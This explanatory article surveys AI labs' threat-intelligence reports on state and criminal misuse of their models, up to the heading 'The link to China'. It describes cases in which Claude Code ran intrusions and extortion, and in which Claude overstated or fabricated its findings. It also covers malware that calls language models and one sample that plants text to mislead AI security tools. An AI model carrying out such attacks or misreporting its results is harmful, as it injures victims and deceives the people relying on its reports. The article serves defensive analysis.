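# AI companies' threat-intelligence reports on state and criminal misuse of their models

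## What the reports are and what they take from cybersecurity

An AI company's threat-intelligence report describes people the company caught using its models to hack, defraud or spread propaganda, and what it did about them. The term comes from cybersecurity, where threat intelligence means evidence about who is attacking, how and with what tools, gathered so that others can defend themselves. A threat actor is a person or group behind malicious activity, whether a state service, a criminal or an activist. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began publishing such reports in February 2024. Google, which makes Gemini, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, started in the first months of 2025.

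OpenAI's series is the longest, with much of it under variants of the title "Disrupting malicious uses of AI". OpenAI published collections of cases in February, June and October 2025, and another, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, in February 2026. It then also issued shorter reports, each covering one or two operations, such as *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). Many of the cases are covert influence operations, which try to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI had exposed 30 of these by October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

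Anthropic has a Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse of Claude and works with the wider Safeguards team on the company's defences. It published reports in March and August 2025 and has published more since. Google's reports come from the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which normally tracks hackers. GTIG published a long study of Gemini's misuse in January 2025, and its periodic reports have been titled "AI Threat Tracker" since November 2025. They cover other AI tools as well as Google's own. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed company practice up to October 2025 and found no such report from xAI, and from Meta only reports about its social media platforms.

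### Two older kinds of report

The labs borrowed the form of these reports from security vendors, the companies that sell protection against hackers. Vendors had published studies of hacking groups for years. In 2013 one of them, Mandiant (now part of Google), tied a group it called APT1 to a unit of the Chinese army and released more than 3,000 technical traces of the group's activity. Later vendor reports tend to have the same parts: a name for the group, a judgement about its sponsor, an account of its methods and a list of traces at the back.

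The other model is the takedown report, in which a social media company describes a network of fake accounts it has removed. Meta issues these quarterly. OpenAI's case studies look more like these. Most entries in its February 2026 collection use the same headings: actor, behaviour, completions (what the model produced) and impact. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) replaces the middle two with "AI activity" and "Non-AI activity", which is sensible because most operations do much of their work without a chatbot.

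The study of propaganda networks and the study of computer intrusions were already converging before the AI labs adopted their methods. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposed a single model for analysing online threats so that investigators could share findings more easily. Ben Nimmo had studied propaganda networks and Eric Hutchins had studied intrusions, and both were then at Meta. Nimmo joined OpenAI as an investigator in 2024.

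The labs also took terms from cybersecurity vendors. An indicator of compromise (IOC) is a concrete trace of an attack that a defender can search for, such as a domain, an IP address or a file hash (a short string computed from a file and used to identify it). Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are an attacker's habits and methods. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by the American nonprofit MITRE, gives tactics and techniques standard names and numbers, though it is less suited to attacks that AI runs by itself. Attribution is the judgement of who is behind an operation. The example below shows what an entry that a defender could use might look like, with an invented group and invented traces.

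| Part of the entry | Invented example | Use to a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | "Paper Heron", a state service, moderate confidence | Foreign ministries, its usual targets, know to look |
| Technique | Emails linking to a false login page (ATT&CK T1566.002, spearphishing link) | Tighten mail filters, warn staff |
| IOCs | The domain login-portal.example and the address 192.0.2.44, active 3 to 19 March | Search mail and network logs for both |

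A security team can run the search in the last row within minutes, but Paper Heron can buy a new domain just as quickly. It will probably keep sending false login pages through many changes of domain, so defenders value TTPs even though they are harder to search for.

The phrase "moderate confidence" describes the evidence for a conclusion. Analysts who follow the American intelligence agencies' usage rate their confidence as low, moderate or high by the quality and independence of their sources, and they state separately how probable the conclusion is. OpenAI mostly uses words of probability, saying for example that an operation "likely" originated in China or that a scam "very likely" originated in Cambodia.

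AI misuse doesn't fully fit this format because prompts, though excellent evidence, are stored on the lab's servers, and a bank can't find them by searching its own network. A lab can share IOCs only when the user typed in a domain, uploaded malicious code or otherwise left something that also exists outside the chat.

### A case from detection to publication

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI's published cases illustrate most of these steps.

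Detection can begin inside the company or outside it. Anthropic lists its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, meaning whatever is public on the internet. A single request rarely shows whether a user is malicious. One group in OpenAI's February 2026 collection ran fake law firms that preyed on people who had already lost money to fraud, but it most often asked ChatGPT for translation, as millions of honest customers do. Investigators therefore have to look at what an account asks for over time and which other accounts resemble it.

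Investigators then try to match what they see in the chats with activity outside them. In a case OpenAI called "Fish Food", a user linked to Rybar, a large pro-Russian network on Telegram, asked for seven tweets in one prompt. The investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI inferred from this that audience size mattered more than the use of AI. Such matches are about the best evidence in the reports, because anyone can look up the tweets.

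Attribution relies on a mix of clues, some stronger than others. OpenAI placed one set of accounts in mainland China because the users were mostly active in mainland business hours and wrote in Simplified Chinese characters while posing as a consultancy in Hong Kong, where Traditional characters are usual. This evidence is inconclusive, since a careful impostor could fake all of it. Stronger evidence came from a romance-scam network, where some users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Sometimes OpenAI doesn't name who is responsible. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company declined to attribute a Russian campaign in Latin America to a specific actor, but pointed to links with an organisation that reportedly took over influence work from the late Yevgeny Prigozhin,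 the founder of the Wagner mercenary group.

Next the lab bans the accounts. This disrupts the operators, but not always by much. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The fifth step may have a more lasting effect. In it, Anthropic uses its findings to change its policies, product safeguards and classifiers, the automated filters that flag signs of misuse.

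Labs share information privately before they publish or at the same time. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) names three groups of useful recipients: hosting and software providers "upstream" of an operation, social media companies "downstream" of it, and open-source researchers. Labs also share information with governments. Finally, the lab alone decides whether to publish and in what detail. Anthropic shares what it has learned "when relevant".

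### What a lab can and cannot see

A security vendor usually investigates a break-in afterwards from the traces left behind, and a social media company sees the finished post. An AI company can see an operation being prepared, including drafts and discarded plans. It often also sees the operators' reports to their own bosses, which spies used to have to steal.

The fullest example comes from a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI tied to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was soon to become Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked the model to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Other status reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics against critics of the Chinese Communist Party, including a fake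 obituary for a living dissident. Investigators could check part of this. A hashtag from the Takaichi status report appeared on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on the false death notices in 2023.

The same case shows how much a lab cannot see. The Takaichi campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. The memes investigators found did not seem to come from OpenAI's models, and the user's reports referred to DeepSeek and Qwen. These are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, where no company logs the chats. A ban or a refusal therefore shows only that the operator stopped using one product.

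The labs also have little information about the effects of misuse. A lab whose model wrote a phishing email does not see whether anybody opened it or what happened inside the victim's network. Google is a partial exception, since Mandiant's staff are called in to investigate break-ins. The labs often rely on what the operators wrote, but operators writing to their superiors have good reason to boast. OpenAI said it could not verify the romance scammers' figures, which suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day. Bot Mutiny reported OpenAI's warning that the claims of the Russian operators in Latin America "cannot be taken at face value", because they had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. Some cases do have outside confirmation, such as the fake law firms, about which the FBI had issued its own public alert.

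### The Breakout Scale

To rate influence operations without relying on such boasts, OpenAI uses a scale that Nimmo published in 2020. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations into six categories by how far they have spread beyond their own accounts and starting community. Nimmo wanted a measure based on observable, verifiable data so that researchers could compare operations as they found them.

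| Category | What has happened | An OpenAI rating |
|---|---|---|
| One | The operation stays in one community on one platform | OpenAI on "Tech and Tariffs", a cluster with possible links to Chinese influence efforts |
| Two | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | OpenAI on "Nine-emdash Line", whose few replies often came from its own accounts |
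| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | OpenAI on "Fish Food", at the top end of the category |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | The articles of "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark", the Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | |

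OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, contains the two highest ratings, which show that applying the scale still takes a lot of judgement. Dark Clark, the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted, fits the definition well. Its operators claimed to have sent schools in Lima a forged official email about holding events on Ukraine; the Peruvian and Polish press ran stories about it, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted. Bogus Bylines placed almost 100 articles under seven invented names. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but NPR identified two, and one was the community section of Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before they appear. It is debatable whether that counts as amplification by mainstream media, although other outlets that ran the articles had large audiences.

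Ratings can also look wrong in hindsight. In October 2024 OpenAI put an operation called "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". When OpenAI looked again in August 2025, the operation's main X account had 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets.

The scale measures how far an operation spreads, but some operations don't need to spread to succeed. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that seek virality but not for those that build relationships or settle into a community. Anthropic had made the same point in April 2025 about a firm that ran fake personas for paying clients. The scale also fails to capture harassment, since a forged obituary can frighten its subject even if hardly anyone else reads it. The labs have no equivalent scale for hacking or fraud.

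### Private channels

Labs leave much of what they learn out of their public reports. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the companies in the pilot as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as ways round a model's safeguards; threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, including the actors and indicators involved; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, including building up indicators of compromise (IOCs) and profiles of threat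 actors.

The scope is deliberately narrow. Romance scams and troll networks do not obviously fall under any of the three headings, so a good part of what the public reports describe must be shared some other way. The Forum says the first year led to concrete security improvements at member firms, but its brief describes none of them.

Companies in the same sector already pool cybersecurity warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs); banks and other financial firms have had one since 1999. Members commonly mark each item with the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code that runs from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, object that this version would serve the critical industries that use AI and leave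 out the companies that develop it. They want a centre where labs and data-centre operators exchange intelligence with agencies such as the NSA and FBI. They also want explicit antitrust protection, because existing safe harbours do not necessarily cover competitors' discussions of attacks specific to machine learning, such as poisoned training data. More than 20 leaders and experts surveyed by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for *AI Security Priorities* ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the field's needs.

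Companies can have good reasons to give less detail in a public account of a case than in a private one. Attackers read the public reports too, so they will drop any published domain and can use a description of how the lab noticed them to avoid being noticed again. Some details would expose victims or bystanders. Companies also share more freely when they know who will receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear that it will lead to regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

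When a lab gives its indicators only to chosen partners, as Anthropic did with an espionage case in November 2025, those partners can search their networks for the indicators and judge whether the lab's account is accurate. Others, such as a hospital or a university researcher, have only the account itself and cannot test it.

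## February 2024 to October 2025: from faster routine work to AI-run extortion

### The first disclosures

On 14 February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had found five hacking groups, tied to four governments, using OpenAI's models. Microsoft, which tracks more than 300 threat actors and the infrastructure they use, supplied the leads, and OpenAI closed the groups' accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes each group in a sentence, and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) profiles them more fully.

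| Group | Link | Main uses of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on the region; drafting text, probably for phishing |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, probably the Revolutionary Guards | Phishing emails, one of them aimed at prominent feminists; help with code |
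| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; debugging; translation |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies |

The attackers could have done most of this with a search engine or a colleague's help. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave attackers only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools without AI offered, as its earlier tests with outside security experts had also found. Microsoft had seen no significant attack that used the models it monitored.

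The finding was probably right for these five groups, but it covered only groups that Microsoft already knew well (Forest Blizzard, for example, is the group that others call APT28 or Fancy Bear). That made the attribution about as firm as it gets in this field, but it also meant that a group nobody was tracking could not have turned up. Neither company published a prompt or an indicator of compromise, so outsiders could not check the account. They could still reuse Microsoft's list of nine ways attackers use language models, which Microsoft proposed to fit into MITRE's catalogues. OpenAI was still sorting its cases under similar labels in October 2025.

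*Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (OpenAI, May 2024) covers five propaganda campaigns. OpenAI rated none of them above Category Two on the Breakout Scale and saw no significant gain in their audience from the use of its services. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (OpenAI, October 2024) reports more than 20 operations and networks so far that year, this time including hackers.

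Most ratings stayed low the following year. In June 2025 OpenAI put "Sneer Review", an operation that was probably Chinese, at the low end of Category Three, and only on the assumption that its likes and views were real. There was good reason to doubt this, because the operators had generated 220 comments about a TikTok video that smeared a Pakistani activist, and the video displayed a total of 199.

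### Google's study of Gemini

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) was the first broad look at state hackers' use of a chatbot. Google identified activity in the Gemini web app by government-backed groups it already tracked, and its analysts reviewed the prompts with help from a language model. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024.

Hackers from more than 20 countries used Google's Gemini. They included more than 40 government-backed hacking groups, known as advanced persistent threats (APTs), according to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*. Lazzaro (2025) reported in *Google’s Gemini is helping hackers work faster but hasn’t unlocked new attacks—yet* that over 20 of these groups were Chinese.

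Iranian groups used Gemini most. One of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian hackers' use. It researched individual defence experts and polished phishing material, while other Iranian groups asked about jamming F-35 fighter jets and about Israel's missile defences. Iranians also accounted for three quarters of propagandists' use. The Chinese groups' questions resembled those of an IT administrator trying to automate chores, but were probably about other people's networks. North Koreans researched cryptocurrency and the South Korean military, and drafted cover letters, which would help the regime place IT workers in Western companies under false identities. Russian hackers used Gemini little, mainly to rewrite existing malware in another programming language or add encryption to code.

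Google found that AI let attackers work faster and in greater volume, but saw no sign that it gave them novel capabilities. Google concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be" and compared it to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits that both security testers and criminals use.

This was much better evidence than five profiles, but it had gaps. Google's headline figures are percentages without totals, so a reader can't tell whether three quarters of the propagandists' use means hundreds of prompts or millions. Low Russian use might mean low interest in AI, or a preference for tools that Google can't see. Google also reported that Gemini's safeguards had worked, since the attempts it saw to bypass them were crude and failed. But an attempt that succeeded because it looked harmless would have been harder to notice.

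The "faster, not new" finding also depends heavily on what counts as "novel". In its case studies, OpenAI usually asked whether the actor could have got the same help from public sources. By that test, a clear explanation of encryption gives nobody a new capability, even if it saves a beginner a year of study. The finding was therefore compatible with a large uplift (how much more an actor could do with AI than without it) for unskilled people.

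### The evidence in two cases

OpenAI's "Peer Review" case is a fair example of the evidence these reports gave readers. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning a cluster of accounts that had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". The pitches described a program that scanned X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for talk about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights protests, and reported it to the Chinese authorities. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that the program's findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. They also had it translate screenshots, some of which announced Uyghur rights protests in Western cities. Another account in the cluster used ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to belong to the program.

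OpenAI inferred a Chinese origin from the language of the prompts, the users' working hours and "other findings" that it did not describe. The code most often referred to one of Meta's Llama models as the program's engine, so OpenAI could not have seen any surveillance it carried out. The company could not determine whether anyone had run the program. It also could not find online any of the few social media comments the same users had drafted.

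OpenAI published the product's Chinese name, which a researcher could search for, but none of the code. A careful reader could accept that someone, probably in China, was building such a tool and trying to sell it, but only the seller claimed that Chinese security services received the tool's reports. The case also suited OpenAI's politics. The company opened its report with a call for "democratic AI", citing its own policy proposals, and pointed out that the operators had used a model from another American lab.

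OpenAI's ScopeCreep case, from June 2025, left more traces that others could find. A Russian-speaking developer hid Windows malware in a fake copy of a tool for video gamers and put it in a public code repository. The developer used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement, then abandoned the account. OpenAI spotted the pattern, and the hosting company took the repository down. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files people upload. OpenAI described the malware's behaviour in enough detail for a security team to recognise it, and judged its features "not particularly novel".

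The main case in Anthropic's first report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), was a business that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients in several countries. The business used Claude to write the posts, as other propagandists had done with chatbots, but also to decide when each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real person's post. Claude also wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting pictures.

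Anthropic did not name any clients. It thought the messages resembled those of state campaigns but had not confirmed a link to any state. It reported that the accounts had engaged with tens of thousands of real users and that no post had gone viral. The user count measures how many people the bots approached and gives little indication of how many replied, let alone changed their minds.

Some outside support came in October 2025, when OpenAI linked the business to an actor it had banned in 2024 under the name "A2Z". OpenAI credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the connection. The two competitors had thus encountered the same operator separately, although neither published the evidence linking the cases.

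The same Anthropic report describes three smaller cases, involving security-camera passwords, recruitment fraud and a novice who built malware beyond their skill. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not confirmed real-world success in any of them. The novice's case turned out to be the most important, because Anthropic made low-skilled criminals a main theme of its next report.

### Anthropic's August 2025 report

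The lead case in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) concerns a criminal it calls GTG-2002 (GTG numbers are the company's labels for groups it has seen misusing AI). The criminal used Claude Code, an agent that writes programs and runs commands, to steal data and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic said this "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including healthcare bodies, government agencies, emergency services and religious institutions.

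The criminal gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods. Claude then scanned for weak points, helped break into networks, and extracted and sorted the stolen records. It also read the victims' financial data to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned each victim's finances and the regulations the victim might have broken. According to Anthropic, Claude made tactical and strategic decisions throughout, including which data to take.

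Anthropic did not name the victims or report whether anyone paid. It shared technical indicators with "key partners" but published none for this case. The long exhibits, which include an attack summary and a ransom note, are labelled "simulated", so readers can't tell how closely they match the originals. The figures for the demands also conflict, with "occasionally exceeding $500,000" in the summary and a range of $75,000 to $500,000 later on. These gaps don't cast doubt on the outline of the case, because Anthropic had the logs of what Claude did. But the public had no other evidence to rely on and couldn't read the logs.

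Another case involves North Korea's fake IT workers, who had already appeared in Google's and OpenAI's reports. Anthropic reported that 61% of their Claude use was front-end web development and 10% was preparation for job interviews. About 80% was consistent with people who already had a job. Some of the questions (again simulated) are very basic, such as how to use Outlook or what an emoticon means. Anthropic inferred that the workers could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude, and that the regime no longer needed to give them years of elite training.

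The claim that the scheme uses AI is among the better-supported claims of this period, because three companies saw it happen on their own services. However, the companies read and cited one another's work, and OpenAI said it could not determine the workers' nationality. The claim that the workers depend completely on AI is weaker, because chat logs record what people asked for help with, and many competent programmers now ask for help with nearly everything.

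The third major case was a seller in Britain, GTG-5004, who had offered ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Prices ran from $400 for the basic program to $1,200 for a tool that hides malware from antivirus software. Anthropic judged that the seller couldn't have implemented the encryption without Claude. For this case, it published screenshots of the listings, the address of the seller's site and a contact email so other investigators could check the evidence themselves. It did not identify any buyers or victims.

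In two shorter cases that Anthropic described, evidence from inside the company matched evidence from outside it. A Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude generating the code. In October 2024, automated checks caught North Korean hackers opening accounts, before they had entered any prompts. The hackers were using addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already published.

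Anthropic's conclusions differed clearly from what the labs had been reporting. Google had written in January that language models on their own were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Anthropic now wrote that criminals were using models to perform attacks, "not just advising on how to carry them out", and that people with few skills were doing work that once took years of training.

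Differences between the products explain part of this. Google had studied a chatbot, whose user has to copy an answer and run it somewhere else, whereas Claude Code can run the command itself. The companies also meant different things by a new capability. Most of the techniques in the British seller's ransomware were already known, and might well have counted as nothing new under OpenAI's test, but this particular person's ability to sell them was new. With phrases such as "fundamental shift", Anthropic claimed more than a handful of selected cases could support, and it gave no figures for how common such cases were.

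The direction was right, though. Later in 2025 Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote that attackers were moving beyond productivity gains and experimenting with AI-enabled malware in live operations. AI executed or orchestrated most of the operations described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026).

### October 2025: old methods and an outside match

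OpenAI's October 2025 report could almost be read as a reply to Anthropic, although OpenAI did not present it as one. OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. It found that actors were repeatedly "building AI into their existing workflows" and saw no evidence that they had adopted new tactics or gained novel offensive capabilities from its models.

Its scam cases fit that description. A probable scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. Another network, probably in Cambodia, sent one of its scam texts to an OpenAI investigator, who could then watch the fraud as a target would. The text led to a WhatsApp group where several investors seemed to be chatting about their profits. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block.

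The two companies' findings are compatible. OpenAI was describing its own cases, in which people took code or text out of ChatGPT and used it elsewhere. It said that in the case it examined most closely, which involved Russian-speaking malware, nobody had run the attacks through its models. A lab that sees mostly such cases will find that AI speeds up old methods. OpenAI also had an interest in reassuring readers. It estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for fraud, but did not explain how it reached the figure.

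The best-supported case in the report is a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that wrote phishing emails and worked on malware. OpenAI matched the accounts to a group that the security firms Volexity and Proofpoint had already described, as UTA0388 and UNK_DROPPITCH respectively. The group's targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The email address behind at least one ChatGPT account had reportedly sent phishing messages. Some of the users' code also resembled malware that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick.

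This counts as outside corroboration because the security firms had studied the phishing emails and malware used in the attacks, while OpenAI had the prompts people used to prepare them. A shared email address is unlikely to be a coincidence, and is much stronger evidence than shared working hours or a shared language. The security firms could also have noticed errors in OpenAI's account by comparing it with their own records. That made them a real check on the lab, although OpenAI did not publish the address and ordinary readers still had to take its word for the match.

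The same report also describes a looser match between some Korean-language accounts and a campaign against foreign embassies in South Korea that the security firm Trellix had linked to North Korea. The accounts and the campaign overlapped in language, time zones and themes. OpenAI declined to make its own attribution and found no evidence that its models had produced the malware Trellix described.

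Even in the stronger match, the work of Volexity and Proofpoint supports only OpenAI's claims about the group's existence, targets and malware. It can't show how much ChatGPT helped, because OpenAI was the only one of the three companies that had seen the chats. OpenAI judged that the group gained only "incremental efficiency", mostly through more fluent emails and quicker fixes to code.

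## November 2025: the dispute over Anthropic's espionage report

### Google's malware samples

On 5 November 2025, eight days before Anthropic published its espionage case, GTIG announced that it had found malware that calls a language model while running. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) called this "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Antivirus programs learn to recognise the instructions that ordinary malware carries, but malware that gets new instructions from a model might look different each time.

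GTIG listed five samples:

| Sample | Role of AI | Status, according to GTIG |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | A model writes the scripts for a ransomware attack | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | A Qwen model writes commands that collect a victim's documents | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | AI tools already on the victim's computer search for passwords and keys | Used in operations |
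| FRUITSHELL | The malware carries text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Used in operations |

PROMPTFLUX got the most attention. Google's analysts found it by searching VirusTotal for files that called Gemini, according to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025). Its unknown author had switched off the function that would have replaced the old code with Gemini's, and GTIG acknowledged that the malware could not yet compromise a device. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in The Hacker News (2025), said that the author had wrongly assumed Gemini knows how to evade antivirus software, and that nothing in the program ensured that a new version would differ from the last one or even run.

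David Sancho of the security firm Trend Micro, quoted in O'Flaherty's *AI Autopsy* (2025), was also unimpressed and thought the samples were no harder to detect than other malware. A call to Gemini would even stand out on a network where nobody uses Gemini, and Google could disable the malware by cancelling its access keys, and had already done so. Researchers at New York University wrote PROMPTLOCK as a proof of concept, and the security firm ESET at first mistook it for a real threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

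PROMPTSTEAL is much better evidence. The Russian group APT28 used it against Ukraine, and Ukraine's computer emergency response team had separately described the same malware as LAMEHUG. GTIG also published two of the malware's prompts. They are requests for simple Windows commands that list system information and copy documents. The hackers could have written those commands into the program themselves. The case therefore shows that a state used AI-enabled malware in a live operation, but not that the AI gave it much of an advantage.

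Calling this a "new operational phase" was an overstatement. GTIG wrote that adversaries were "deploying" such malware, while Google (2025), in a summary for a general audience, wrote that they were "experimenting". John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told O'Flaherty that most of it was experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical", which seems about right. In the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, GTIG again wrote about "productivity gains".

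Still, Google's critics could argue about particular lines of code. GTIG had described how the samples worked, and some were on VirusTotal, where more than a third of the leading scanners already detected PROMPTLOCK. Anthropic's critics had no comparable material to examine.

### Anthropic's account of GTG-1002

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published on 13 November, described a group that the company labelled GTG-1002 and judged "with high confidence" to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic had detected the group in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

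The group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at "as many as four" and adds that the US government was not successfully breached. Some coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by claiming that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

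The operators chose each target and entered it into a program they had built to divide an attack into small jobs and assign them to several copies of Claude. Claude ran ordinary security-testing tools, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic said Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

People still made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They approved the move from scouting a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic gave approximate times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty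 minutes on review and approval.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic believed the espionage campaign was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". It contrasted the campaign with GTG-2002, an earlier extortion case in which it said humans were still very much directing operations. In August, it had emphasised that Claude made tactical and strategic decisions throughout that case. The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, but each suited the report it appeared in.

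### The missing indicators

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise and did not name any of the attackers' tools. A security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted by The Stack, argued that this defeated the purpose of a threat-intelligence report. djnn expected it to include domains, file hashes, IP addresses, the tools used and a mapping to MITRE ATT&CK. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that the report contained nothing a defender could act on.

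These demands were fairly reasonable. Volexity had published indicators for the Chinese phishing group UTA0388 a month earlier, and OpenAI had mapped behaviour to ATT&CK in its October report.

In response, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. His account, if true, answers any suspicion that Anthropic had no indicators.

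Another reply is that indicators would have been of little use here. A commenter called KC argued a version of this under Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), noting that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and asking whether the attack's speed and scale mattered more. The argument has some merit, because the hash of a popular network scanner would match the copies that thousands of legitimate testers use.

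But the attackers also needed servers, and Anthropic described dedicated systems for running commands remotely and a callback service, which a hacked machine contacts to confirm that an exploit has worked. A victim's logs might contain these systems' addresses. Klein also said that the group's infrastructure overlapped with that of earlier Chinese groups, so the company evidently had details distinctive enough to match.

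The weblog mbgsec (2025) also complained that Anthropic had given defenders no hard data but had given capable hackers a "blueprint". That is probably unfair, since Anthropic published no code, Klein considered the framework the hardest part to build, and researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier that year. But the complaint raises the right question of who would have gained from each missing detail.

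| Missing detail | Value to defenders | Value to imitators |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and domains of the attackers' servers | High: they could search their logs from September | Almost none |
| Names of the open-source tools | Some: they could check that their alarms detect them | Low: the tools are public and Anthropic named the types |
| What Claude's activity looked like in a victim's logs | High: they could write alarms for similar attacks | Some: they could change their timing to avoid notice |
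| How often Claude failed and people stepped in | Some: they could judge how serious the threat is | Some: they would know where to put their own staff |
| Prompts and the framework's code | High for other AI companies, low for most others | High |

Anthropic had good reason to keep the prompts and code private, but much less reason to withhold the server addresses two months after it banned the accounts, unless the authorities were still watching the servers or publication would have exposed a victim. It gave neither explanation, though it published indicators in 2026. A description of how Claude's activity looked in a victim's logs might have been the most useful addition, because it would have remained useful after the servers were gone. djnn had asked how a response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent on its network, and the only clue Anthropic had published was the speed of the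 agent's activity.

### The link to China

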